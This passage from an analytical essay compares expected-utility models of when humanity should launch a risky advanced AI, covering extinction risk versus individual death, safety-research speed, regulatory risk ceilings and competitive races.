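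The critic who made that calculation pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom says the risk of catastrophe can also stand for the expected fraction of people who die. The models therefore treat a 32% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of a random 32% of people, with long lives for the rest. The critic thought almost everyone would find the second option horrifying. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about later generations should prefer it, because the survivors could rebuild.

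Jones ends with a similar warning about his own model. His planner treats the death of 10% of the population and a 10% chance of extinction as equally bad, because each person has the same chance of dying in both cases. Jones notes that many people see a difference, and that accounting for it could lower the acceptable risks.

Bostrom answered that the 97% figure shows only when launching raises life expectancy, not when it is acceptable. He also suggested that killing a random part of the population might differ morally from allowing a technology to develop, and that people who care about equality might object to some people dying while others lived for centuries.

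The first answer is correct, but the critic's argument applies equally to the 32% in the timing model. The second does not apply if the scattered deaths are also an accident, such as an unpredictable side effect of the new medicine. The third oddly implies that everyone dying is in one respect better than a third of humanity dying, because it is more equal. None of the three gives someone who wants humanity to continue a reason to treat the two risks alike.

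### Humanity as the patient

A simpler model from 2021 considers only whether humanity survives. Each year humanity faces a small risk, λ, of extinction from causes other than the launch, such as nuclear war or engineered diseases. A successful launch removes that danger and a failed one causes extinction. The probability of surviving until a launch at time t is e^(−λt), and the probability that the launch succeeds is p(t). Humanity's overall chance of survival is the product of the two, so to maximize it, humanity should wait as long as p's proportional growth rate per year is greater than λ.

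If the launch risk falls at a rate r and the background risk is λ a year, humanity should launch when the launch risk reaches λ/(λ + r). With a background risk of 0.1% a year and a launch risk that falls by 10% a year, this threshold is about 1%. The model assumes that survival is so valuable that nothing before the launch matters by comparison, and it leaves out futures worse than extinction.

This is almost the same formula as Bostrom's, with humanity's yearly risk of extinction in place of the average person's yearly risk of death. In Bostrom's example, the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year. Under his formula, humanity should wait about 9 years and launch at a risk of about 32%. Under this one, it should wait about 64 years and launch at about 2%. Neither model uses a curved utility function. The whole difference comes from considering the risk to humanity rather than to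 the people alive now, since humanity can survive the deaths of all its present members.

A government that mainly feared its own destruction might behave more like Bostrom's patients. If it faced a 1% yearly risk of being destroyed, it should launch once the risk from launching had fallen to about 9%. A new safety technique that cut that risk from 12% to 8% could do harm, because the government would launch when humanity would do better to keep waiting.

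Competition can have a similar effect. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that if the market is large enough, firms will race to build AGI even though reaching it has a negative expected value. A single planner would stop. Jones's and Bostrom's models include no rivals, so they do not capture this effect.

### How quickly safety research works

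All the advice about waiting depends on how fast safety research progresses, which nobody has measured. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers a regulator who must set the rules before knowing how fast that is. The regulator promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and, so that a rival cannot catch up, to delay development by no more than 12 months.

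Without further safety research, the risk from the final system in Gan's main scenario would be about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. Gan estimates that this would take at least 17 months if a company devoted all its computing power to safety. Development normally takes 18 months, so the regulator has 30 months in total. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can satisfy both promises.

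One workable policy is to do only safety research at first and then develop the system at the usual speed. Because computing power quadruples in a year, a company that starts development a year late needs only an eighth of its computing power for it instead of half, which leaves more for safety. At the lowest productivity for which this policy keeps both promises, the probability of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years.

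Gan does not put the two on a common scale, so the model alone does not determine whether the exchange is worthwhile. The exchange would raise expected utility under almost any of the utility functions above. But the figures come largely from one forecasting group's judgements, and a regulator who trusted them too much might promise a level of safety that research could not deliver.

### One rule, different advice

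Jones, Houlden, Bostrom and the 2021 model all maximize expected utility, so they do not disagree about whether the rule applies to a choice that people can make only once. In Jones's model, the acceptable risk falls from 35% to 4.9% when the utility function curves more sharply, then rises to 29% when success also halves the death rate. In Bostrom's, the launch date shifts by years depending on the pace of safety research, and by decades if the goal is humanity's survival.

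Replacing expected utility with another decision rule would also change the advice, though not always by as much. If Bostrom's 40 and 1,400 years were certain lifespans, a chooser with Buchak's risk function p² would launch at any risk below about 83%, compared with 97% under expected utility. Someone horrified by the 97% threshold would find 83% little better, and probably disagrees with Bostrom about whose future is at stake.
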